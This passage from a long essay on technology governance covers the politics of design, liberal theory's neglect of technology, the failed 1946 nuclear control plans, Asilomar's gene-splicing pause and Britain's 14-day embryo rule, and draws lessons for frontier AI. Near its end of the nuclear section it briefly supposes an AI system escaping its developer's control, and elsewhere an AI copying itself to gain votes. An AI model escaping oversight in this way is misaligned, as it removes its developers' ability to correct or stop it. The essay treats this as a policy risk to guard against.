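Risse's history of voting is a safer illustration. American parties used to print their own ballots, often with a symbol so that people who couldn't read could vote. The Australian state of Victoria introduced secret, government-printed ballots in 1856. Massachusetts adopted them statewide in 1888, and by 1896 most Americans voted that way. Politicians had resisted partly because a secret ballot made it hard to check whether the voters they had paid voted as agreed. The change reduced vote-buying, but it also required voters to read, which made voting harder for immigrants, formerly enslaved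 people and the uneducated poor.

If Winner is right, engineers and their employers make part of the decision about a technology when they choose its design, before any legislature discusses it. A legislature that acts later has to undo those choices as well as add new rules.

### Liberal philosophy's neglect of technology

In *Brave New World*, Risse (2023) argues that mainstream liberal philosophers, among whom he counts himself, have paid too little attention to technology. He writes that they do not normally discuss it explicitly and tend to assume that their other theories cover it. Marxists and some followers of Martin Heidegger did make technology central. So did philosophers of technology such as Winner and Jacques Ellul, but people can earn doctorates in political thought without engaging with them.

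The political theorist Danielle Allen sees a similar gap in government. In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies (*Prof. Allen*, 2026), she says that policymakers have a blind spot about how new technologies can disrupt political institutions. Neither she nor Risse counts publications or policies, so these are the impressions of well-placed insiders. In a review of Risse's book *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, published under the same title, Eggert (2025) finds that the book's deeper concern is what political philosophy should aim to do.

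The neglect has since eased. *AI and Political Theory* (2026), a survey chapter that had not yet been peer-reviewed, covers work on justice, democracy and rights, including unjust algorithms, online public debate, human rights for the digital age and the disputed possibility of rights for AI systems. It also discusses which basic assumptions theorists may have to rethink.

The chapter is part of a report by a task force of the American Political Science Association, with more than 50 contributors. According to Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026), the editors released drafts in May 2026, before publication, because the subject was changing so rapidly. One editor, Persily (2026), writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* that change is nearly outpacing human academics' ability to analyse it.

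Some assumptions of political theory may need to be rethought rather than updated. The liberal philosopher John Rawls thought that questions of justice arise among people who depend on one another and have to share limited resources. *Artificial Persons* (2026) points out that this may not hold for AI systems, if some of them ever count as persons. Such a system could last indefinitely and easily make as many copies of itself as the available computers could run. Democratic theory also assumes that we can count people. If one system split into a thousand copies on the morning of an election and merged them again that night, we could not use "one person, one vote" to determine how many votes it had.

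This may be a missing idea, since no earlier theorist had much reason to work it out. But it matters only if AI systems can be persons, which is disputed. Most present problems of AI governance do not depend on it.

### The case that existing theory is enough

Farrell and Shalizi think that talk of an unprecedented transformation misleads people. They treat AI as a social technology like markets, bureaucracies and democracy, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relations among people. These older systems also handle more information than any person could, by replacing a complicated reality with a simpler summary, which Farrell and Shalizi call coarse-graining. A price summarises what it took to produce something, a census category summarises a household, and a language model summarises an enormous body of text. Every summary leaves something out, and the omissions help some people and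 hurt others, as the grades of grain did.

If this is right, political theorists have had two centuries of practice since the Industrial Revolution. Farrell and Shalizi draw on Herbert Simon, who studied both AI and public administration, to show how the older work can help. Much of an official's work is choosing between aims that have no common measure, which is a problem for the view of some enthusiasts that advanced AI will replace officials and carry out leaders' orders without distortion. During the Second World War, for example, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. A computer can maximise a quantity once someone has defined it, but it can't determine how much civilian hardship a tank is worth.

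This argument is persuasive, and it would still hold if AI improved greatly, because the problem is disagreement about values, not a shortage of intelligence. Farrell and Shalizi cite Hall as one of the writers who promise a new Age of Reason, but he concedes that no amount of intelligence can undo conflicts of values.

Other parts of their case depend more on how the technology develops. They call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and they expect any AI descended from current methods to handle rare cases worse than common ones. Both claims could turn out to be wrong even if the political theory is sound.

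Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that lawmakers keep treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and that each of these inherited categories leaves something out. The EU's AI Act, for example, borrows from product safety law, so in their view it focuses closely on particular uses and too little on who controls the underlying systems. They propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises.

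Theorists who call AI systems actors claim that these systems shape decisions in ways nobody can fully trace to one human being, not that they are conscious. But the same is true of markets and bureaucracies, so this alone does not show that older theory fails. In practice, the label matters because it affects who is held responsible, and theorists who use it have to make sure that the company behind an AI system cannot use it to escape blame.

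### What theory would have to settle in advance

Whether the theory is old or new, it would have to answer some questions before a dangerous capability arrives, including who may decide. Companies now make many of the decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private firms that set norms for speech, visibility and access on a massive scale, often outside the institutions whose authority the public recognises. Several AI companies have published principles or "constitutions" for their models, but Hall objects that the company writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it at any time.

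He suggests a constitutional convention at which companies, researchers, civil society and governments would negotiate binding rules. The proposal leaves open who would choose the delegates. An elected legislature has a clearer claim to decide, because voters can remove its members. But the people who would bear the risk may live in other countries and have no vote in its elections.

Political theorists would also have to settle on whose behalf the decision is made. Dewey would say everyone whom the consequences seriously affect. Jonas would include people not yet born, who cannot vote or object and whose interests can conflict with those of the living. If a government delays an AI system that could design both medicines and poisons, patients who are ill today may die waiting, but if it does not, the victims may be people whom nobody can yet identify. Sidgwick would count all of these lives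 equally, but the government would still have to estimate how likely each outcome is.

The hardest question is what right anyone has to restrain something that has harmed no one yet. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) allows society to use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, so the harm need not have happened already. Towns, for example, limited how much gunpowder a merchant could store even if he had never had an explosion. But everyone knew that gunpowder could explode, whereas people disagree about what a new capability will do.

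Suppose delaying a system would certainly cost 50 lives, and releasing it now carries a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths. The expected loss from release is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 lives, so delay is better. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is 10 lives, and release is better. Two reasonable people who accept the same principle could reach opposite conclusions because their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Jonas's preference for the bad forecast would not settle their disagreement, since he meant it for threats to humanity as a whole.

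Voluntary restraint would probably not remove the need for such a right. Hammond imagines cheap glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothes. Everyone might prefer a world without them, but each person gains by wearing a pair, so an informal agreement would soon break down. A ban would hold only if somebody inspected people's glasses, which would also threaten privacy.

Hammond also warns that restraints can outlast the reasons for them. He notes that after the attacks of September 2001, fear of flying plausibly led to about 1,600 extra road deaths in the United States within a year. Public fear of terrorism later subsided, but the new security measures stayed, and governments found other uses for them. A right to restrain a technology before it does harm therefore needs a rule for when the restraint must end.

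## Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1970

Physicists foresaw a nuclear arms race before anyone had built a bomb. The United States presented a detailed plan for international control to the United Nations within a year of the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945. Yet the first worldwide treaty on which countries could have nuclear weapons did not come into force until March 1970. Ignorance explains very little of this delay, because governments had the warning and a proposal almost from the start.

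### Warnings before Hiroshima

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that neutrons might set off a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction causes more. He patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. In 1939, after chemists in Berlin had split uranium, he asked other physicists to stop publishing their results, but a team in Paris published anyway. That summer he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. At this stage Szilard was calling for secrecy and an American research programme.

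The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was the first to press national leaders for international control of nuclear weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that he urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open negotiations. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but the president mainly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk.

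Szilard joined the next attempt. He was one of seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, who wrote to the secretary of war in June 1945. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. It argued that secrecy could not prevent the race because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. Buying up the world's uranium would not prevent it either, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some of its own. The report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

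Franck and his colleagues wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries doubt any later American offer to give up the bomb. They suggested that an international board could then control the weapon by rationing uranium ore so that no country had enough for bombs, although this would also rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, the board could allow unlimited production and track every pound of uranium.

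The government's own panel of scientists, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, did not support the demonstration. In their *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, they wrote that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, and that scientists had no special competence in political problems. Hardly anyone else could join the argument, because so few people knew the bomb existed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this secrecy is a large part of why serious work on international control began only after Hiroshima.

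### An international owner for uranium

In January 1946, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission. The State Department asked five consultants to work out what the United States should propose to the commission. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Oppenheimer was their physics expert, and the other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. Their proposal is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, whose committee oversaw the work.

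Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously concluded that banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check would fail. A reactor that generates power also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so inspectors would have to discover what a country intended to do with it. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check the workers as well as the instruments. Few able scientists would want to spend a career on such dreary policing. Inspectors who did no research of their own could not recognise a factory that worked on a principle they did not know.

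The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the facilities for dangerous work, including uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as producing radioactive substances for medicine, under licence from the authority.

International ownership changes what an inspector has to prove. Suppose 30 countries run reactors and one of them secretly diverts plutonium. If national reactors are legal, finding one doesn't show a violation, so the inspector must look for missing plutonium. If only the authority may run such reactors, a national reactor is itself the violation. The same applied to uranium mines. The consultants called an unauthorised mine a "red light" because other countries would not have to wait to see what its owner did with the ore.

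The plan relied on a physical bottleneck. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions. Thorium could also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. The consultants also wanted the authority to spread its plants among several countries so that, if the system collapsed, no country would be left with all of them.

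One part of the plan was weak even on technical grounds. The authority would supply countries with "denatured" fuel, which had an isotope added to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse this with enough effort. Other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the hopes placed in it were misguided.

The transition was a bigger problem. The United States already had bombs and would hand over its knowledge and factories in stages. The plan set no date for the country to stop making bombs, and Acheson's committee left that decision to the American government.

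### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, kept the report's international authority but added swift and certain punishment for anyone who broke the rules. Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch reasoned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. He also left more of the mining and refining to private companies than the report had.

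Baruch's critics thought the veto he was fighting over did not matter. Acheson and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the United Nations would collapse anyway, and the other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that several delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". But Baruch had little room to compromise, because he had firmly told the American public that the veto must go.

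The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted a survey of the world's uranium to be one of the authority's first tasks, while the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore reveal valuable secrets early, and the United States could withdraw having given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. The earlier Acheson-Lilienthal plan had the same problem, since it also began with raw materials and left the bombs until last.

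Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban the bomb, destroy their stocks within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. In October, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. A Soviet scientific adviser also expected any international authority to be American in practice, since the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations.

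The Soviet position on inspection did soften. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the bodies would belong to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

On 31 December 1946, the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the plan had no realistic chance of adoption by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948.

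### Why the talks failed

Franck and colleagues had predicted that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire for agreement, could prevent a deal. The American and Soviet governments did have little trust in each other. They were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and Soviet spies had stolen secrets from the Manhattan Project.

But later evidence suggests that Stalin did not want a deal either. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In October 1946, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

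Historians have also accused the Americans of bad faith. On one reading, Baruch designed his plan as propaganda, knowing that the Soviet Union would refuse it. Zaidi and Dafoe treat this as an alternative view of Baruch's motives, but they think that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. The accusation is better supported against Stalin, because he had committed himself to a bomb before he saw any American plan, though the United States also kept building bombs during the talks.

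The American monopoly made an agreement seem less urgent in Washington, because many officials thought it would last for years. One war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956. As late as 1948, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that the Soviet Union used axle grease where Americans used fine lubricating oils. A better estimate had been available since September 1944, when two senior science officials told the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years.

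Verification would have been a serious obstacle even if both sides had been sincere. Inspections have to reveal enough to expose a secret weapons programme, but the same information can show an enemy where to attack. Suppose that inspectors must see at least *n* sites to be confident that a country is not cheating, and that its government can safely show them at most *m*. An agreement is possible only if

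n ≤ m.

In 1946, *n* was very large, because a secret plant could be anywhere in the Soviet Union. Stalin's *m* was close to zero, because he opposed any foreign missions on Soviet soil. He had some reason to fear that inspectors would help the United States choose targets. Several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war.

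Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have changed the result. They suggest that success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides. Their argument is persuasive, although they acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

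### A law in one year, a treaty in nearly 25

The United States legislated much faster. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, little more than a year after the first test, putting the country's bomb factories and nuclear material under a new civilian commission. Congress had begun with a bill that gave the armed forces more influence, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it. In January 1946, as part of this campaign, Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped write the Franck Report, asked the army to declassify it, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

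The national law may even have made an international agreement harder. The scientists who lobbied for civilian control had less time to study the plans for international control, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the fight in Congress also made international control a more partisan issue.

| Date | American law | International rules | First bomb tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1945 | | | United States |
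| August 1946 | Atomic Energy Act | | |
| December 1946 | | UN commission backs the Baruch Plan, which then stalls | |
| August 1949 | | | Soviet Union |
| October 1952 | | | Britain |
| 1957 | | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | |
| February 1960 | | | France |
| 1963 | | Partial Test Ban Treaty | |
| October 1964 | | | China |
| July 1968 | | Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | |
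| March 1970 | | Non-Proliferation Treaty enters into force | |

Congress could pass its law without the consent of any rival, but international rules became possible only when diplomats asked for less, especially on inspection. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert material from it, but it does not own their mines or reactors. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance with little or no on-site inspection. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to check them.

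The Non-Proliferation Treaty divided countries into two groups. The five that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons and did not have to open their weapons sites to inspectors, but they promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The others promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

The lag was almost 25 years, counting from the first test to 1970. But the consultants of 1946 had wanted a world in which no country had its own bombs, and no rule ever achieved that. The delay also meant there were far more weapons to control. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to using theirs during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

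The later Non-Proliferation Treaty still probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. However, many countries also had less reason to build a bomb because a nuclear-armed ally protected them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Zaidi and Dafoe studied these negotiations for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They find it remarkable that influential people in a country with a monopoly on the bomb seriously considered giving it up. Proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy after a large enough shock. But much of the support was shallow, and people like Baruch abandoned international control once the Soviet Union rejected their preferred terms. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy can keep policymakers badly informed. The hopes for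 denatured fuel also show the danger of relying on an unproven technical fix.

The idea most worth borrowing from 1946 is to ban an act that others can see, so that nobody has to prove its purpose. For AI, this could mean banning any very large training run outside an approved facility, whatever its stated purpose. Advanced chips and large data centres would take the place of uranium mines.

Computing hardware would be a weaker bottleneck for AI than uranium and plutonium are for nuclear weapons. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without one of those materials, but better methods can reduce the computation that an AI system needs. A trained model is also software, which a thief can copy and run elsewhere, whereas a country that wants more plutonium has to make it or steal it.

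Another difference is that governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies develop most AI. Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep doing so regardless of what governments do. AI is also already used throughout the economy. In 1946, an international authority could have taken over the world's reactors without closing many businesses, but taking over AI now would affect companies and customers in almost every country.

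Two further differences make restraint harder to negotiate for AI. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while some of the gravest risks from AI are still theoretical. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack also gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which a more capable AI system stops being an advantage, so rivals have more reason to keep building better ones.

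Some writers conclude that AI agreements should be less ambitious than Baruch's plan. Signore Galilei, in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, takes the plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity, and calls for agreements that make it politically easier to do so.

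The treaties of 1963 and 1968 support the case for partial measures, but they left thousands of weapons in place and relied on fear of retaliation to keep governments from using them. That fear would not restrain an AI system that had escaped its developer's control, or a small group that used AI to make a biological weapon. An agreement that most countries obeyed might still fail against dangers like these.

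## Genetic engineering and embryo research: rules written before the capability

Rules on factory accidents and nuclear weapons came late, but there are two counterexamples in biology. In 1974, scientists who had recently learned to splice genes suspended some of their own experiments before the work had hurt anyone. In 1990, Britain limited how long a laboratory could grow a human embryo, and no laboratory came near the limit until 2016.

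### The pause on gene splicing

Researchers make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies the new DNA each time it divides.

In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a method simple enough for many laboratories to use, so one scientist's caution could no longer prevent such experiments.

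In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked other scientists to postpone two types of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. One would give bacteria a new ability to produce toxins or resist antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had more to gain from the technique than almost anyone. The signatories could not force others to comply, but no breach came to light.

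About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace the pause. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg and his fellow organisers, noted that the techniques had no practical application yet. It recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. It advised against a few experiments, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous germs.

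### How the NIH matched containment to risk

The recommendations became the model for guidelines at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, as the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* explains. In June 1976 the NIH made these guidelines a condition of its grants. The guidelines combined physical barriers, which keep bacteria inside the laboratory, with biological ones, which make bacteria unlikely to survive if they get out.

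| Level | Requirement in 1976 |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with standard hygiene |
| P2 | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside than outside, so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | A sealed facility with airlocks and showers, as for the deadliest natural viruses |
| EK1 | A standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that survives poorly in the gut |
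| EK2 | A strain so weak that at most 1 cell in 100 million could keep the new DNA going outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness had been confirmed by tests in animals |

Suppose a technician spills a small flask that holds 10 billion bacteria of an EK2 strain. The expected number that could keep the new DNA going is at most

10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁸ = 100.

One kind of barrier could partly make up for the other. DNA from primates seemed the most likely to carry viruses that infect people, so it required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. DNA from other mammals required only P3 with EK2. The NIH also banned a few experiments, including any deliberate release of the altered organisms.

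These levels rested on guesses, which researchers then tested. At a workshop in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even if it carried foreign DNA. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH ran one of the feared experiments in a P4 laboratory, putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, and often not infectious at all. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment.

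Strictly speaking, these rules came after the capability, though well before deployment. Cohen and Boyer had their method in 1973 and the guidelines followed about three years later, although the voluntary pause covered the most worrying work for part of that time. The first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, was not approved in the United States until 1982.

### What Asilomar left out

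Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy in private. They had chosen the participants and the agenda, and they would have to work under whatever limits they recommended. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the same complaint in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there. It suspended the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents who did not work in the field. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead with extra safeguards. Its decision suggests that a wider group at Asilomar would have reached a similar conclusion about laboratory safety, though one city is weak evidence.

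A more serious objection is that the agenda was too narrow. The organisers set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings to concentrate on accidents. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the conference, but the Soviet Union secretly used the new techniques to develop them. Conditions on American research grants could not prevent this.

Other critics thought the rules were too strict. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but soon decided that the danger was imaginary. Since most of the experiments turned out to be safe, nobody can show that the guidelines prevented a disaster. They delayed some research, but only briefly, because the NIH could loosen its own rules without asking Congress. That delay seems reasonable, since even the inventors of the method did not know then how dangerous it was.

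### The 14-day limit on human embryos

The limit on embryo research is a clearer case of a rule that came before the capability. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) sets out the British version. Nobody may grow a human embryo in a laboratory after the primitive streak appears, or for more than 14 days after the process of creating it began. The primitive streak, a band of cells that shows where the body's main axis will form, normally appears at around day 14. Until about then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people argue that it is not yet an individual.

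The 14-day limit on embryo research came from the United States. In 1979, a year after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the Ethics Advisory Board reported to the American health department that research on embryos was acceptable up to 14 days, when an embryo has normally finished implanting in the womb. The government did not act on the report and let the board lapse in 1980. Federal rules still required the board's approval for IVF research, so no such project could get federal money for more than a decade.

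Britain took up the idea. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* recounts that advances in IVF led to a committee of inquiry in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Her report proposed the 14-day limit in 1984. She later said the committee had not chosen the number arbitrarily, but she also valued its simplicity. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying "Everyone can count up to 14."

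Parliament took another six years. In 1985, the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing scheme to show that they could keep to limits. In 1990, the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research on embryos up to 14 days old. The resulting Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made research beyond that limit a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

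In May 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York announced that they had grown embryos for longer than anyone before. The Verge Today reported that the embryos still appeared to be developing after 12 to 13 days, and that the scientists then destroyed them to comply with the limit.

| Step towards the limit | Date | Time before May 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Advisory Board report | May 1979 | 37 years |
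| Warnock Report | July 1984 | almost 32 years |
| British Act passed | November 1990 | 25½ years |
| Limit in force | August 1991 | almost 25 years |

The rule took effect about 25 years before the capability it governed existed. *Human embryo research*, by the law firm Bristows, says that growing an embryo for longer than two weeks was "a purely imaginary notion" to the people who drafted the Act.

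The same Act came late for IVF treatment, however, leaving clinics without a statutory regulator until 1991, 13 years after Louise Brown's birth. In *Distinguishing law and behavioral change*, Bennett Moses notes that the first court case about harm to an embryo arose from conduct in 1973, five years before Brown was born.

### Why Parliament could act early

The 14-day rule did not depend on a forecast, because its supporters thought that growing an embryo past a certain stage was wrong whatever the consequences. Parliament only had to choose the stage, although members disagreed deeply about which it should be. Asilomar's participants, by contrast, had to estimate how likely bacteria were to escape and cause disease, and they overestimated the likelihood.

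Inspectors could easily check compliance by comparing a laboratory's records with a calendar. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to carry out inspections, and required its licence for any work on embryos outside the body. The field was small at first. According to HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), just over 6,000 patients had IVF in 1991, compared with more than 52,000 in 2023, and a typical clinic in the 1990s belonged either to the National Health Service or to the doctors who worked there. Public money funded much of the research, which gave scientists another reason to follow the rules.

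The limit also ruled out nothing that researchers could actually do in 1990, and after the 1985 vote they knew that the alternative might be a complete ban. This makes the rule's success less impressive. Insoo Hyun and two colleagues, quoted by The Verge Today, wrote in 2016 that it had worked "partly because it has been technologically challenging to break it". Its first 25 years therefore show that a legislature can write a rule early, but not that scientists will obey one that stops them from doing work they are capable of. The first evidence on whether they will comes from 2016, when both teams stopped in time.

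### How an early rule ages

The Act's definition of an embryo became outdated before its limit on embryo research did. The 1990 law defined an embryo as one in which fertilisation was complete, but the scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 did so without fertilisation. In November 2001, a High Court judge ruled that a cloned human embryo therefore fell outside the Act. Nineteen days later, Parliament made it a crime to place such an embryo in a womb. Higher courts overturned the judge's ruling, and Parliament widened the definition in 2008.

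Embryo models now raise a similar problem. These are clusters of stem cells that copy features of an early embryo, made without egg or sperm. In 2023, Jacob Hanna's laboratory in Israel produced one that resembled a 14-day embryo after about eight days, so counting days does not show how far such a model has developed. The primitive streak would be a better test, but the law applies it only to embryos, and these models may not count as embryos.

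In Harvard Gazette's *You're getting a divorce. What happens to the frozen embryo?* (2026), Hyun said that no embryo model could yet develop into a human being. British researchers follow a voluntary code on such models. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, wants legislation that distinguishes models from embryos and bans placing a model in a womb. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*, the council would also ban models capable of feeling pain, again setting a rule before the capability, which may never exist.

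Pressure on the 14-day limit has grown since 2016. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, stopped listing the growth of embryos past 14 days as a prohibited activity, according to Origo's *Brit tudósok lazítani akarnak az embrió kíséltetekre vonatkozó törvényen* (2023). The society called for public discussion first and did not set a new limit. Its guidelines cannot override national law.

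In 2024, the HFEA recommended that researchers be able to apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days. The law stops research at day 14 or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, so if Parliament only replaced 14 with 28, scientists would gain hardly any more time. The HFEA's chief executive confirmed that the reference to the streak would also have to change, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

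Supporters of a longer limit want to study the weeks in which many miscarriages and birth defects begin. *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* describes two groups of opponents. Some reject all embryo research, and others think scientists should learn more from the first 14 days before they ask for longer. Another objection, one of principle, is that a moral limit has an unclear purpose if it moves as soon as it starts to stop anyone. A 15-day embryo is the same in 2026 as it was in 1990, but the benefit that society gives up by keeping the limit has changed. Whether that matters depends on whether people saw the limit as absolute or as a compromise, and the votes in Parliament suggest they saw it as a compromise.

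Public opinion is hard to read. Origo describes a British exercise in which 70 people, chosen to broadly reflect the population, spent 15 hours with scientists, ethicists and others. Most favoured some extension or change if regulation stayed strict. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, points instead to overwhelming opposition in the HFEA's consultation. People chose whether to answer the consultation, which tends to overrepresent those with strong views, but 70 people is a small sample, and few voters will ever spend 15 hours on the subject.

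The limit was still 14 days in late 2026. On 4 June, the government told the House of Lords that it had no time to reform the Act in the current parliamentary session (Hansard, 2026). The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been reviewing the rule, and in December its *Public dialogue* still described the limit as in force. The Dutch senate voted 38 to 35 in November to let scientists create embryos for research, but the new law also keeps the 14-day maximum, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

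The rest of the Act is more clearly outdated. The HFEA cannot fine a clinic, so it must choose between mild measures and suspending or removing a licence. It also has no power over companies that arrange fertility treatment online, such as Apricity, which closed suddenly in December 2024. The HFEA proposed reforms in 2023, but the government had not formally responded when Nuffield's director complained about the delay in PoliticsHome.

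The NIH began to loosen its guidelines within three years, while the British limit has not changed in the more than ten years since laboratories approached it. This is partly because a funding agency can revise its own conditions, whereas changing an Act takes time in Parliament. Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA, suggested in the June debate that the limit could be extended through secondary legislation, which takes less parliamentary time. That would make the rule easier to update, but it would also make it easier for a government to weaken a promise that had persuaded many people to accept embryo research.

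### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Few organisations can develop frontier AI, just as few could do embryo research in 1990. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and very large data centres, so a regulator could identify every developer. This advantage disappears once a company publishes a model's weights, a problem that embryo research never had.

Officials can measure the computation used to train an AI model and set a limit on it, much as the 14-day rule limits how long researchers can grow a human embryo. But the 14-day rule worked because ordinary embryos develop at roughly the same speed, and it stopped working for embryo models made from stem cells, which need not follow the same timetable. A fixed limit on computation would similarly go out of date as training methods improve.

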